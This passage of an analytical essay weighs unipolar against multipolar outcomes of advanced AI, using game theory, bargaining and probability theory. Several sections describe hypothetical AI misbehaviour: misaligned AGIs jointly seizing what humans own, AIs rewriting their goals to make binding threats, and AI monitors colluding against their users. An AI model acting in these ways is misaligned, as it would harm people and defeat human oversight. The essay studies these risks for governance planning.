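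*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for two developers, each either always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each expects 59 points. If an unsafe developer has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, it expects about 85 points against a safe rival and about 48 against an unsafe one, while a safe developer facing an unsafe one expects only 5.4. Each therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual safety. Mutual recklessness remains the only stable result until the chance of losing everything reaches about 52 per cent. From there up to 92 per cent, either mutual safety or mutual recklessness can persist, and which one does depends largely on what each developer expects of the other.

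Safety research may not be enough to end such a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, with the danger growing as the leader moves further beyond what safety research can handle. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, the technology is more dangerous, or the firms are more patient. But if the danger grows linearly, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

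### Failed bargains

If several powers survive the race, they still have to find a way to coexist, even if each has AI that serves it faithfully. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that aligned agents can still fight if the people they serve have conflicting interests.

War harms both sides, so there is usually some deal they would both prefer. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 20 worth of damage to each side. The first expects 60 − 20 = 40 from a war and the second expects 40 − 20 = 20. Any division that gives the first between 40 and 80 is better for both. If they can't divide the territory, they could draw lots, giving the first a 60 per cent chance of getting it all. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial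 Intelligence*, describes a version of this in which both sides trust the same war simulator and accept its result.

The bargain fails if the two states disagree about who would win. If the first state thinks it has a 90 per cent chance and the second thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, the first won't accept less than 70 and the second won't accept less than 50. They would need 120 between them, and there is only 100. New AI weapons make such disagreement more likely, because neither side has seen them used and each has reasons to hide what its own can do. Even if both sides agree on the odds, the bargain can still fail because of the lack of trust Fearon described.

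A party can also bargain too hard by committing itself early. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. AI systems may be able to bind themselves faster and more convincingly than governments can, for instance by rewriting their own goals. Letting rivals inspect one another's systems might expose a dangerous commitment before it is complete, but it might also encourage such commitments, because a commitment only sways a rival who can see it.

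Extortion works in a similar way. A threat does little harm if nobody carries it out, but a system that has bound itself to carry out its threats will sometimes have to do so, harming both itself and its victim. Clifton expects the losses from failed bargains to grow with the power of those involved.

Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models avoided collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. In another study from the same year, five models ran simulated nations, and all five escalated conflicts in some way, even from neutral starting conditions. The systems available in 2026 are far more capable than those tested, but it is unclear how much better they would do, if at all.

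AI could also make peace easier. An AI adviser may misjudge an opponent less often than a frightened general does. If two AIs are very similar, each may reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and so choose to cooperate. They may also be able to prove their intentions by showing each other how they work, but most results on this kind of proof are still theoretical.

These remedies assume that each side can understand the other. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that bargaining between AIs and humans is especially likely to fail because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently. A world where some of the poles are AIs that nobody can overrule might therefore be less stable than one where every AI belongs to a state.

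### Losing influence without an enemy

Competition could also leave humans powerless without a war, a coup or a disaster. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. Critch blames "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue much as before whoever carries out each part, and warns that planners looking for a culprit could fail to find one.

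Suppose automated companies build machines, mine the materials for them and sell mostly to one another. A company that slows down so its human directors can understand its decisions loses orders to one that doesn't. If regulators close the fastest company, the next fastest takes its customers. The pressure to produce stays the same, so replacing any one company does little good.

Aligning a company's AI with its shareholders doesn't give them the means to stop everyone else from making the economy uninhabitable. The AI presumably wouldn't use the company's resources against them, and would warn them of the danger, which they would want to stop. But a company that withdrew alone would lose its income and barely change the outcome, just as one safe developer does badly in a reckless race. The case that alignment protects shareholders is stronger if the AIs can also negotiate a halt on behalf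 of all the shareholders and enforce it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry from companies to the other systems that people depend on. People could lose influence through many small shifts in how those systems work, without a single breakthrough or a hostile AI. An elected government might keep all its formal powers while AIs generated most of the tax revenue, wrote the laws and produced what voters read. Dependence on human labour now restrains dictators. It also gives ordinary people influence in a competitive economy, where it could disappear in the same way.

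Whether this could stay gradual is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose influence. Yet the same accounts expect AI to erode the economic and political systems that hold society together, which also fund data centres and keep the power on. If those systems broke down early, AI progress might stall, and people might get a chance to regain control in a much poorer world.

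### Whether good values survive competition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether good values can survive competition. The answer depends on how large a competitive disadvantage they create. Imagine two blocs that start with equal economies and never attack each other. One lets AIs make every decision and doubles its output each year. The other requires people to review important decisions and grows by 80 per cent a year. After ten years the second bloc has 26 per cent of their combined output, and after twenty it has 11 per cent.

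An actor can hold some good values without falling behind its competitors. A group that wants to use its wealth to relieve suffering could grow as fast as its greediest rival and become generous later. Values put an actor at a disadvantage when they limit how it behaves while competing, for example by ruling out threats or requiring decent treatment of digital workers. Hammond and colleagues list selection among AI agents as a risk for this reason. If customers keep the negotiating agents that win the most for them, and bluffing helps agents win, honest agents will become rare even if no customer wanted a dishonest one.

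Growth matters less if a slower-growing actor can defend what it has. A bloc with 11 per cent of world output and a secure nuclear deterrent could still live by its own rules, so this kind of selection may shrink the influence of good values without removing them. The danger is greatest where small actors can't protect themselves or faster-growing ones take control of resources that everyone needs.

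### What rivalry protects

Much of the case for having many powers is that it avoids the dangers of having only one. People can leave a bad government, and other states can put pressure on it. An organisation may also not want to find hidden dangers in its own AI systems, but its rivals can look for them.

Several powers can try different ways of living with AI. If each of ten has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a good arrangement, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent. The others benefit only if they can recognise the success and copy it. An arrangement that makes people happier but slows growth by a fifth might lose out to faster-growing rivals before anyone copies it.

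Trade between people with different values might matter most. Suppose one group values the nearer half of the resources in space at 90 and the distant half at 10, while another group's values are the reverse. If each group starts with half of both regions, its share is worth 50 to it, but they can trade so that each holds all of the region it prefers, which it values at 90. Neither has to persuade the other to change its values. A dictator with either set of values would have no need to offer the other group anything.

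MacAskill and Moorhouse base their hopes for a very good future on this kind of trade, but they also warn about threats. A group may find it easiest to get a concession by threatening to create something the other side hates. If the first group would value the outcome of such a threat 200 points below the outcome of the swap, a 20 per cent chance that someone carries it out lowers the expected value by 40 points, which cancels the whole gain from trade. The worst threats would target the people who care most about preventing suffering, since they would concede the most to avoid it. Trade is therefore a reason to prefer a multipolar world only if that world's institutions can both enforce deals and prevent extortion.

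Rivalry doesn't guarantee competition either. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite. Algorithms can learn to cooperate against customers for profit without being told to. AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work for humans might similarly learn to cooperate against the people relying on them.

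### One AI or a population of them

The best-known numerical argument for many AIs comes from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. They suppose that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. In a unipolar outcome, the single superintelligence therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. In a multipolar outcome with many superintelligences, about 10 per cent of them are aligned and can speak up for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the multipolar outcome is safer, because an aligned minority may be enough to protect people. They compare humanity's position to that of small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions.

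Whether a minority of aligned AGIs is enough depends on how large it has to be. The table shows the chance that the aligned share reaches each of two possible thresholds, assuming each AGI's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Number of AGIs | At least 5% must be aligned | At least 20% must be aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.2% |

A large population of AGIs makes the share that is aligned more predictable. That is good for humanity if 5 per cent is enough, but if 20 per cent is needed, a hundred AGIs are much worse than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that the argument needs a "critical mass" of aligned AGIs, but nobody knows how large that is.

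The independence assumption is also doubtful. Developers use similar training methods and data, they copy one another, and a single company can run millions of copies of one model. If these shared features make the systems either all aligned or all misaligned, humanity has the same 10 per cent chance with a hundred AGIs as with one. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the systems are linked in this way and a 40 per cent chance that they are independent, humanity's chance with a hundred AGIs and a 5 per cent threshold is about 45 per cent. That is less than half the figure in the table but well above 10 per cent.

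The misaligned majority might also combine. If 90 per cent of the AGIs agree to take what humans own and divide it among themselves, the aligned 10 per cent can't outvote or outfight them. But the misaligned AGIs may have nothing in common except that they don't share human values. If they form two hostile blocs with 45 per cent of the power each, the aligned minority could give either side a majority and demand protection for humans in return. So humanity would be safer if misaligned AGIs disagreed with one another, but disagreement would also make them more likely to fight.

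Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take the objection about conflict most seriously, since humans could die as bystanders. A single war with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone would cut the 98 per cent figure to 49 per cent, still leaving the multipolar outcome well ahead. Repeated risk is worse, because a 5 per cent chance of such a war every year would reduce humanity's chance of survival to below 10 per cent after 45 years. They accept that the one-time risk of a single AGI could be safer, but on balance they prefer many.

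Their conclusion also depends on alignment being unlikely. If 90 per cent of AGIs are aligned, a single one gives humanity a 90 per cent chance, and a multipolar world can do only slightly better. Even a one-off war with an 11 per cent chance of killing everyone would then make the unipolar outcome safer. If AIs reliably obey their operators, the comparison is about which humans hold power and how often people who command superintelligent systems can be trusted.

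### Comparing the stakes

Clifton, who is looking for ways to prevent destructive conflict, regards a unipolar outcome as preferable at first sight, at least once the dominant actor is secure, because that actor would have no rival to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start from the chance that a single winner is misaligned. They tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome because more AIs give humanity more chances of finding an ally. Both positions are reasonable because they start from different dangers.

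Small differences in the inputs can change the ranking. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, and a dominant actor has a 50 per cent chance of achieving it and otherwise produces nothing of value. The unipolar outcome is then worth 50 on average. Suppose also that a multipolar world wastes 30 per cent of the possible value on defence, distrust and bad deals, and may destroy itself. Its average value is 56 if the chance of destruction is 20 per cent, and 42 if the chance is 40 per cent. The two outcomes are equal when the chance is about 29 per cent. Planners cannot determine from the evidence available in 2026 whether the actual chance would be above or below that figure.

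The two scenarios also differ in how the danger is spread over time. A unipolar outcome puts most of the risk into one event, the choice of who or what takes control, and a bad choice may be locked in. A multipolar world can correct some mistakes, but it has to keep avoiding catastrophe year after year. It can also still become unipolar, whereas a unipolar world can become multipolar only if the dominant actor falls apart or gives up its power. That is a reason to prefer several powers while people are still learning what a good future would be, provided that peace is likely to hold in the meantime.

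Some of the worst harms could arise in either a unipolar or a multipolar outcome. A reckless race can precede either one. Humans can lose their influence to one AI or to an economy full of them, and rivals can also lock in a bad settlement by treaty. A unipolar outcome is more worrying if alignment is hard, AI failures are mostly independent and great powers can keep the peace, while a multipolar one is more worrying if alignment works but bargaining fails. Neither is clearly worse given what anyone now knows, but one could still turn out to be several times worse than the other.

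## Whether equal probabilities are justified

A planner who gives unipolar and multipolar outcomes equal weight could be making any of three claims. The first is that the two outcomes are about equally likely. The second is that nobody can defend any estimate of the odds, so a strategy should favour neither outcome. The third is that researchers may have leaned towards one outcome for years and should now correct for it. Better forecasts could refute the first claim without affecting the third, because researchers can neglect a scenario whatever its odds.

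No published strategy appears to defend an exactly even split. The nearest thing is the early Metaculus median of 50 per cent, which later fell and which few individual forecasters may have believed. Anyone arguing for equal weight has to build the case from work done for other reasons.

### Whether the odds are about even

The evidence covered so far doesn't converge on a probability near one half for each scenario. Close rivalry between developers makes a multipolar outcome more likely, at least in the near term, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model favours a unipolar one, with a probability of at least two-thirds if all orderings of the three durations are equally likely.

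War games provide a little evidence for multipolar outcomes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies racing to build transformative AI. An outside expert questioned the three lead facilitators about almost 200 hours of play, and the facilitators reported that teams often reached the technology at the same time, which led to multipolar outcomes. Players constantly stole one another's models and methods, and losing blocs often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

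Theft and the use of force could also prevent dominance in reality. But the game starts with four or more major players, and its designers chose the rules that determine how fast a leader can extend its lead. How often an outcome occurs in the game is therefore weak evidence of its probability in the world.

The speed of progress could also shift the odds. A central uncertainty for the Centre for Future Generations is whether open-weight models will stay competitive or a few laboratories will dominate the frontier. It expects open developers to fall behind if progress is fast, because AI-assisted research would help the closed laboratories extend their lead and governments would want to control the technology. A planner might put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 60 per cent if progress is fast and 20 per cent if it is slow. The overall odds would then be even only if fast progress had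 a 75 per cent chance. If fast and slow progress were equally likely, the chance of a unipolar outcome would be 40 per cent.

A 50 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome is a defensible forecast, but so is 35 or 60 per cent. The difference hardly matters for many decisions, because moving from 50 to 40 per cent cuts the ratio of unipolar to multipolar odds by only a third, while the stakes in the two outcomes could differ several times over. "About even" is a reasonable rough description of the uncertainty, as long as nobody treats exactly 50 per cent as a finding.

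### Equal odds as a default

The claim of ignorance has a long history in probability theory. Jakob Bernoulli introduced what he called the principle of non-sufficient reason, and John Maynard Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference in 1921, according to *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018). It applies to a list of k outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility. If nothing we know makes any of them more plausible than the others, each has a probability of

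1 ÷ k.

With two outcomes on the list, unipolar and multipolar, each gets one half.

The principle of maximum entropy extends this to cases where we know something. Entropy measures how much uncertainty a set of probabilities leaves. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that fit the known facts, so that we don't claim more knowledge than we have. Odds of 50–50 have an entropy of 1 bit, for example, and odds of 80–20 have about 0.72 bits. As *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* notes, with no known facts this gives 1/n for each of n outcomes, the same answer as the principle of indifference. But if a planner had good evidence for a 40 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome and no idea whether a firm, a state, a coalition or an AI would be on top, maximum entropy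 would give each of the four 10 per cent.

### How the list changes the answer

Both principles need someone to write the list first, and different lists give different odds.

| How the planner lists the outcomes | Items | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unipolar; multipolar | 2 | 1/2 |
| A firm, a state, a coalition or an AI dominates; multipolar | 5 | 4/5 |
| Unipolar; two, three, four, or five or more powers | 5 | 1/5 |
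| One human-run actor dominates; one misaligned AI dominates; multipolar | 3 | 2/3 |
| Four kinds of dominant actor; ten kinds of rival pair | 14 | 2/7 |

The ten pairs in the last row consist of four with rivals of the same kind, such as two states, and six with rivals of different kinds, such as a state and an AI. The planner has the same knowledge in every row, but the chance of a unipolar outcome ranges from 20 to 80 per cent.

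Applying indifference to separate yes-or-no questions leads to a contradiction. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a University of Pittsburgh course page, illustrates this with colours. If an object is either red or not red, indifference makes the chance of red one half, and the same reasoning gives one half for black and one half for blue. The three chances add up to 3/2, which is impossible because the object can have only one of the colours. Giving a chance of one half each to a firm, a state and an AI dominating the world produces the same impossible total.

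A planner who wants the most detailed list of outcomes has no natural place to stop dividing them. "A firm dominates" divides into one outcome for each firm, and each of those divides again by year and by method. A planner who averages over several lists still has to choose which lists to include.

The problem also affects quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler that nobody can be evenly uncertain about both a number and its reciprocal, even though they carry the same information. Suppose AI capability takes between 1 and 12 months to double, and dominance requires a doubling time of less than 4 months. If every doubling time in the range is equally likely, the chance of meeting that condition is 3/11, or 27 per cent. But the same range is also 1 to 12 doublings a year, with dominance requiring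 more than 3. If every rate is equally likely, the chance is 9/11, or 82 per cent.

One reply from defenders of indifference is that the process producing the outcome sometimes justifies a particular list of possibilities. The six faces of a die are physically alike, so swapping their labels would change nothing that affects the roll. *Against Self-Location* (2024), which discusses a related principle in the philosophy of physics, argues that specifying a list is no advantage without a reason to think it is the right one. Unipolar and multipolar outcomes lack the symmetry of a die's faces, because swapping their labels would also require changing the facts about chips, submarines and research feedback.

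Another reply is that our vocabulary reflects some of our knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jon Williamson, a philosopher who defends maximum entropy, argues this about the choice of a formal language. The argument might justify listing just two outcomes if strategists had chosen the words "unipolar" and "multipolar" because each outcome happens about half the time. But they chose the words because the two outcomes call for different policies, which is no evidence about how likely either is.

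A more rigorous version of the principle of indifference may still be possible. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that the standard mathematics of probability can't by itself separate valid from invalid uses of the principle, and offers a precise formulation in inductive logic. But any version still requires equal ignorance about the outcomes, and a planner in 2026 has evidence about lags, computing power and nuclear deterrence. Even though that evidence points in different directions, it is a reason to weigh what is known, however roughly, before falling back on equal probabilities.

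Assigning equal probabilities may not be the right response even to complete ignorance. In *Ignorance and indifference*, the philosopher John Norton (2008) argues that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing should have the same attitude to "one actor dominates" as to "one firm dominates", although the second is only one way the first could happen. Probabilities can't express this attitude for all the ways at once, because the probabilities of the separate ways have to add up to the probability that one actor dominates.

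### The pull of the list on real forecasters

People tend towards equal probabilities even if they have never heard of the principle of indifference. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probability judgements are biased towards an even spread over whatever list of events they are shown. They think a typical person starts by giving every event the same probability, then adjusts too little for what they know. Their first two studies found this bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. The next two found that it weakens as people know more about the subject, but the fifth found it even among leading experts in decision analysis. Fox and Clemen concluded that other explanations, such as that naming an event makes it easier to think of, could not fully account for the results.

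Even the wording of a question can suggest a list of possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several experiments from a 2003 paper by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. In one of the original experiments, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job candidate's chance of success. The median answer was 40 per cent when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23 per cent when it suggested one winner among several candidates.

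Ding and Feldman tested 603 American participants, far more than the original experiments had. They confirmed most of the findings they tested, including the one about the job candidate, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for an earlier finding that wording affected people's willingness to take a gamble. The pull is therefore real but probably smaller than the early studies suggested.

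Forecasters given only two options, "singleton" and "multipolar", may drift towards 50 per cent. The Metaculus question offers that choice, so its early median of one half might partly reflect the format. Nobody can tell how much without asking similar forecasters the question in another form.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a combination of the support for an event and a prior belief. Suppose forecasters have evidence that supports a 30 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome, but they start from equal odds for each item on a list and move only halfway to that figure. They would answer 40 per cent if the list had two items, unipolar and multipolar, and 55 per cent if it split the unipolar outcome into four kinds of dominant actor. An interviewer who showed each list to a different group could use the 15-point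 gap to recover the 30 per cent, provided that both groups had the same evidence and adjusted by the same proportion.

### Giving a range instead

A planner who doesn't trust any single number can use imprecise probabilities, which means keeping every probability that the evidence allows, for example everything from 20 to 70 per cent for a unipolar outcome. The planner is then like a committee whose members each hold a different probability, and believes only what all the members agree on.

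A range of probabilities can show how much evidence supports an estimate, which a single probability cannot. If about half of a hundred tosses of a coin came up heads, we have good evidence that the next toss has a 50 per cent chance of heads. We have no such evidence for a coin nobody has tossed, but indifference between heads and tails gives the same 50 per cent. The range could be a single point for the first coin and 0 to 100 per cent for the second. If the range for a unipolar outcome is 20 to 70 per cent, the evidence supports a probability of at least 20 per cent for that outcome and at least 30 per cent for a multipolar one. The remainder, which is 50 per cent here and always zero for a single probability, measures how much the evidence leaves open.

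Many people treat known and unknown odds differently when they bet. In a problem by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the choices make sense if the person gives blue a range of probabilities from zero to two-thirds and prefers known odds. Some experiments suggest that this pattern is less common than people used to think.

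A range still lets a planner draw some firm conclusions. Consider three hypothetical measures, with their benefits in arbitrary units:

| Measure | Benefit if unipolar | Benefit if multipolar | Expected benefit at 20% | Expected benefit at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | −4 | −1.2 | 5.8 |

A is better than B anywhere in the range, so the planner can choose between them without a more precise estimate of the odds. C is worth doing only if the chance of a unipolar outcome is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The range doesn't settle whether to do C, so the useful research question is whether the chance is above or below 29 per cent, not whether it is 45 or 55 per cent.

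The planner can't treat the midpoint, 45 per cent, as the best estimate. That would turn the range back into a single number, and the range is no evidence that the middle is more likely than the ends. The planner also can't conclude that the two outcomes are equally likely just because neither is clearly more likely.

A small improvement to one option can decide a choice at 50–50 odds but not when the odds are treated as unknown. Suppose one programme is worth 100 in a unipolar outcome and nothing in a multipolar one, and a second programme is the reverse. At 50–50 they are equally good, so raising the value of one to 101 makes it the better choice. If the probability of a unipolar outcome could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, the extra unit doesn't decide between them, because some probabilities in that range still strongly favour the other programme. Someone who says the odds are unknowable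 but lets every small advantage decide is in effect using 50–50.

Ranges can also lead to mistakes if planners consider decisions separately. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. Someone with no idea of the odds could reasonably refuse either one, but accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Two governance programmes with the same payoffs would each look doubtful given a range of 20 to 70 per cent, because each could have an expected gain or an expected loss. A funder who reviewed them in different months might reject both and lose the certain gain. Elga took this as a reason to insist on precise probabilities. Others replied that some rules for deciding with ranges forbid refusing both bets, though those rules give odd results in other cases.

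Very wide probability ranges are of little use. If new evidence is twice as likely in a world heading for a unipolar outcome as in one heading for a multipolar outcome, a range of 20 to 70 per cent moves to about 33 to 82 per cent, but a range of 0 to 100 per cent stays the same whatever the evidence. To learn from evidence, a planner therefore has to rule out the extremes, which takes judgement. That judgement is also open to bias. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's upper and lower estimates also shift with the list of outcomes they see.

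A range of probabilities is still a more honest way than equal probabilities to express that we don't know which outcome is more likely. It lets a planner favour neither outcome without claiming to know that they are equally likely.

### Why averaging forecasts is different

Giving forecasts equal weight has a good record, which can look like support for giving the two scenarios equal odds. Robert Clemen reviewed the research in *Combining Forecasts* (1989) and concluded that combining forecasts often improves accuracy substantially. Simple methods, such as a plain average, often did well compared with more complex ones. Economists came to call the continued success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle.

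The usual explanation is that fitted weights contain errors. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors, with variances of 100 and 150. The ideal weights are 60 and 40 per cent, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 60. A plain average gives 62.5, only slightly worse. But if someone relies on a short track record and wrongly chooses weights of 90 and 10 per cent, the variance is 82.5. Nobody has a track record of forecasting who will hold power after transformative AI, so there is no data for fitting weights, and a plain average of the available forecasts is a sensible choice.

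Averaging, however, weights forecasters equally, which is different from assigning each outcome a prior of one half. If three forecasters put a unipolar outcome at 20, 30 and 70 per cent, their average is 40 per cent. Adding a fourth forecast of 50 per cent, merely because there are two outcomes, would raise the average to 42.5 per cent without adding any information. The research on averaging is a reason to leave out that fourth forecast unless somebody has evidence for it.

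Forecasters who have read the same few essays share many errors, so averaging more of their forecasts helps less than it seems to. Averaging can also make two questions look related when no forecaster thinks they are. Suppose one forecaster gives a unipolar outcome and easy alignment a one-third chance each, another gives them two-thirds each, and both consider the questions unrelated. Their average probability for a unipolar outcome with easy alignment is 5/18, or about 28 per cent, whereas multiplying the averaged chances of one half each gives 25 per cent. A planner who needs the odds of combined scenarios should look at each forecaster's estimate for the combination rather than infer from the averages how its parts are related.

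### Correcting for neglect

Advocates of decentralised AI argue that researchers have neglected multipolar scenarios. They say that most detailed stories about a fast transition end with AI development concentrated in a national project or with one AI escaping human control, and that many people assume a single controlled project would be safer. They claim only that multipolar outcomes deserve more study, so they don't need to show that such outcomes are likelier or better. Some of these advocates fund decentralised AI projects and so have a stake in the conclusion. They also support it with arguments rather than a count of the work on each side.

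The claim that multipolar scenarios are understudied is too broad. Models of AI races, research on bargaining between AI systems and work on gradual disempowerment all deal with several competing actors, and most published scenario sets include at least one multipolar future. But while there is plenty of work on how competition goes wrong, there is much less on a peaceful balance between several AI powers, as the gaps in those scenario sets suggest.

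In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, argued for a broader outlook that includes several perspectives on advanced AI. These include superintelligence, a varied ecology of many AI systems, and AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. His argument supports studying AI governance from more than one perspective, but it doesn't support assigning equal probabilities to unipolar and multipolar scenarios. The ecology perspective is close to a multipolar outcome, while the general-purpose perspective is about how technologies change economies and societies, and fits either outcome.

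If one scenario has been neglected, correcting that means giving it more than half of new funding for a while. Suppose past work amounts to 80 units on unipolar outcomes and 20 on multipolar ones, and a funder can pay for 60 more. Dividing the new work equally would bring the totals to 110 and 50, while making the totals equal would take all 60 units for multipolar work. Equal totals are the right target only if both scenarios deserve the same amount of work, which the neglect argument assumes without support. Neglect does give a reason to think that the next study of a little-explored scenario will probably teach more than the next study of a familiar one. That advantage shrinks as the work catches up, and it isn't evidence about which scenario is more likely.

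### Several powers first, one later

The two scenarios may also happen one after the other. Some forecasters expect fierce competition at first, followed by either a dominant winner or closer cooperation. A planner who believes this shouldn't average the probabilities for the two periods. If the chance of a multipolar world is 90 per cent early in takeoff and 30 per cent at the end, the average of 60 per cent is wrong for both.

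A better approach is to give each stage its own probability. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that several powers are still competing when AI starts to transform the economy and, if they are, a 50 per cent chance that one of them later dominates the rest. Suppose also that an actor already dominant at the start stays dominant. The chance of a unipolar ending is then 10 per cent plus half of 90 per cent, or 55 per cent. The chances of a multipolar period and a unipolar ending add up to more than 100 per cent because both can happen in the same future.

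A multipolar period may come before one power dominates, and this is the best reason to prepare for both scenarios because it doesn't depend on even odds. If the chance of one power dominating after that period were 90 per cent instead of 50, the chance of a unipolar ending would rise to 91 per cent, but the multipolar period would be just as likely. Safeguards against a dominant actor also have to be put in place during that period. In the Intelligence Rising games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see agreements that guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to success, and states can only negotiate such agreements while more than one of them has power.

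The argument is weaker if the multipolar period is very short. Several powers compete today, so some period of competition before takeoff is certain, but a fast takeoff could end it within months. In that case, treaties and institutions that take years to build would have to exist already. A planner who expects a fast takeoff might focus mostly on the terms on which a single project would hold power, while one who expects a slow takeoff might focus mostly on keeping the peace among rivals. Both planners would be preparing for both scenarios without having a reason to divide their effort equally.

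## How to turn scenario weights into a division of effort

A planner who gives the two scenarios equal odds still doesn't know how to divide a budget. If governance work could prevent most of the harm in a unipolar outcome but hardly any in a multipolar one, most of the money should go to unipolar work despite the equal odds. If the first few million pounds spent on either scenario do far more good than the next few, both should get some money, even when one scenario is nine times as likely as the other.

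### What goes into a weight

A scenario deserves more effort if it is likely, if a lot depends on how it goes, and if people can do something about it now. Multiplying these gives its weight:

weight = probability × stakes × leverage.

Stakes are the difference in value between the scenario going well and going badly. Leverage is the share of that difference that a given amount of governance work would secure. Dividing each scenario's product by the sum of the two products makes the weights add up to one.

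Suppose the odds are even and the stakes are 100 in both scenarios, but the same effort secures 3 per cent of the stakes in a unipolar outcome and 1 per cent in a multipolar one. Multiplying the probability, the stakes and the share secured gives 1.5 for the unipolar scenario and 0.5 for the multipolar one, so the weights are 75 and 25 per cent. If the chance of a unipolar outcome were only 25 per cent, both products would be 0.75 and the weights would be equal. A planner who thinks the odds are even may therefore have no good reason to split effort equally, even though a planner who thinks a unipolar outcome is unlikely can have one.

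Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses similar reasoning to compare early and late arrival of fully automated AI research, though it counts the stakes as part of leverage. It values work against AI takeover as the reduction in risk times the value of the future without a takeover. It roughly estimates that such a future is 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation arrives by 2035 than if it arrives by 2027. At the top of that range, cutting the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The value of work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, is the improvement times the chance that humanity avoids a takeover.

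That last factor could matter a lot for unipolar and multipolar outcomes. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gave a unipolar attempt a one-quarter chance of avoiding catastrophe and a multipolar attempt three-quarters. On those figures, a reform that adds 10 points to the value of every surviving future adds an expected 2.5 points in the unipolar case and 7.5 in the multipolar one. Work to prevent catastrophe has more room to help in the unipolar case. The weights for the two scenarios can therefore depend on the kind of work.

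The scenarios can also have different weights for different people. Forethought suggests that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately have the most leverage if advanced AI comes soon, while funders have more if it comes later, because large sums take time to spend well. An employee of the leading laboratory may be able to influence its charter but not a treaty, and a diplomat may be in the opposite position.

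### Constant returns

Suppose every unit of effort does as much good as the one before. If the weight of a unipolar outcome is w and it gets a share x of the effort, the total benefit is

w × x + (1 − w) × (1 − x).

If returns are constant, moving a unit of effort from multipolar to unipolar work gains w, the weight on the unipolar scenario, and loses 1 − w. If w is above one half, the unipolar scenario should therefore get all the effort, even if the weights are 51 and 49 per cent. If the weights are equal, every split is equally good, including putting all the effort into one scenario. An even split is never better than all the alternatives under constant returns, so the case for one must rest on something else.

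### Logarithmic returns

Returns usually diminish because people solve the easier problems first. Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposes in *The law of logarithmic returns* that in fields with many different problems, each doubling of total effort adds roughly the same benefit. He applies this to research and to lobbying for a range of related policy changes, which is close to what AI governance organisations do.

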